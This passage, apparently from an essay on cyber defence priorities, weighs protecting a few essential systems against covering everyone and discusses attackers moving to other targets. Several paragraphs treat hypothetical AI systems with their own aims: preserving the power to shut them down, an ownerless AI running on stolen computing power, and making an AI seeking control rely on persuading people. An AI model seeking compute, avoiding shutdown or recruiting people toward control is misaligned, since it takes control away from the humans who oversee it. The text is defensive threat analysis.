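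Defenders against directed attacks should secure weak networks first, because a shutdown control does nothing about files that agents have already copied. Against AI systems with aims of their own, defenders should first preserve the ability to shut the machines down. People can recover from a bad year of intrusions if they can still cut the power, but they may not recover if they have given up that ability. The choice is often easier than it sounds, because keeping control can cost much less than regaining it. A waterworks, for example, spends almost nothing by leaving a key switch on its controllers when it modernizes the rest of the system.

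### Everyone or the essential few

CCE favors a few essential organizations and systems. Oberhaus describes a project with a natural gas company in which the Idaho team examined thousands of miles of pipeline to find out how an attacker could cut off gas-fired power plants. The team narrowed the threat to a handful of compressor stations and digital assets, which the company can afford to protect thoroughly. Village schools will not get that kind of attention. The US government has spent more than $40 million on CCE since 2018, and the laboratory has completed more than 35 major projects and training programs. That is over $1 million for each, although the money also paid for other work.

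Essential services also face unusually capable attackers. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organizations that support it in the year to May 2026, and believed that about three-quarters were linked to states.

But attacks are common across sectors. *Regulatory Outlook*, published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, cites a survey in which 43% of UK businesses and 28% of charities had experienced a breach or attack. In the budget example, each dollar spent on separating the port's networks prevents $6 of loss in an attack on the port, while each dollar spent on patching at the school prevents $2.40 of loss in an attack on the school. The school is therefore the better investment if it is more than two and a half times as likely as the port to be attacked.

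Small organizations also affect other people's security. An intruder can use a supplier's email account to deceive its customers, and an AI system without an owner could run on computing power stolen from thousands of neglected networks. It makes sense to decide whom to cover separately for each type of measure. Blocking malicious domains nationwide and having suppliers patch all their customers' software at once cost little for each extra organization, so these measures should cover everyone. Float switches and custom-built networks need engineers on site, and there are only enough engineers for the few essential organizations.

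### Attackers who move elsewhere

One objection to any list of priorities is that attackers will move to whatever it leaves unguarded. Freeman and colleagues expect this to some extent because they assume that attackers try easier paths first. They describe a Ukrainian power company that noticed an intruder months before the blackouts of December 2015 and tried to remove it. The company didn't fully succeed, but hindering the intruder may have spared it from the attack. Other companies, which had noticed nothing, lost power that month.

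Whether defending a target helps a country depends on where the attackers go next. If protecting a port makes them attack a school instead, the possible loss might fall from $4 million to $300,000. If they attack an identical port along the coast, the defense helps only the first port. Port operators will rarely consider losses at other ports, so a national authority has to consider them, and it should first fund measures that protect every port at once. Attackers also differ in how easily they can switch targets. A criminal who wants a ransom can choose among thousands of victims, whereas a state that wants to black out one city has few alternatives. An AI system looking for computing power would be more like the criminal, because almost any data center would do.

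Gruetzemacher would use displacement deliberately, closing the routes that work reliably through software so that an AI system seeking control would have to rely on uncertain ones, such as persuading people to help. Each attempt risks exposure. If one person in five would report such an approach, and the system needed to approach ten people, the chance of at least one report would be 89%. A report helps only if the people who receive it believe it and have the authority to act.
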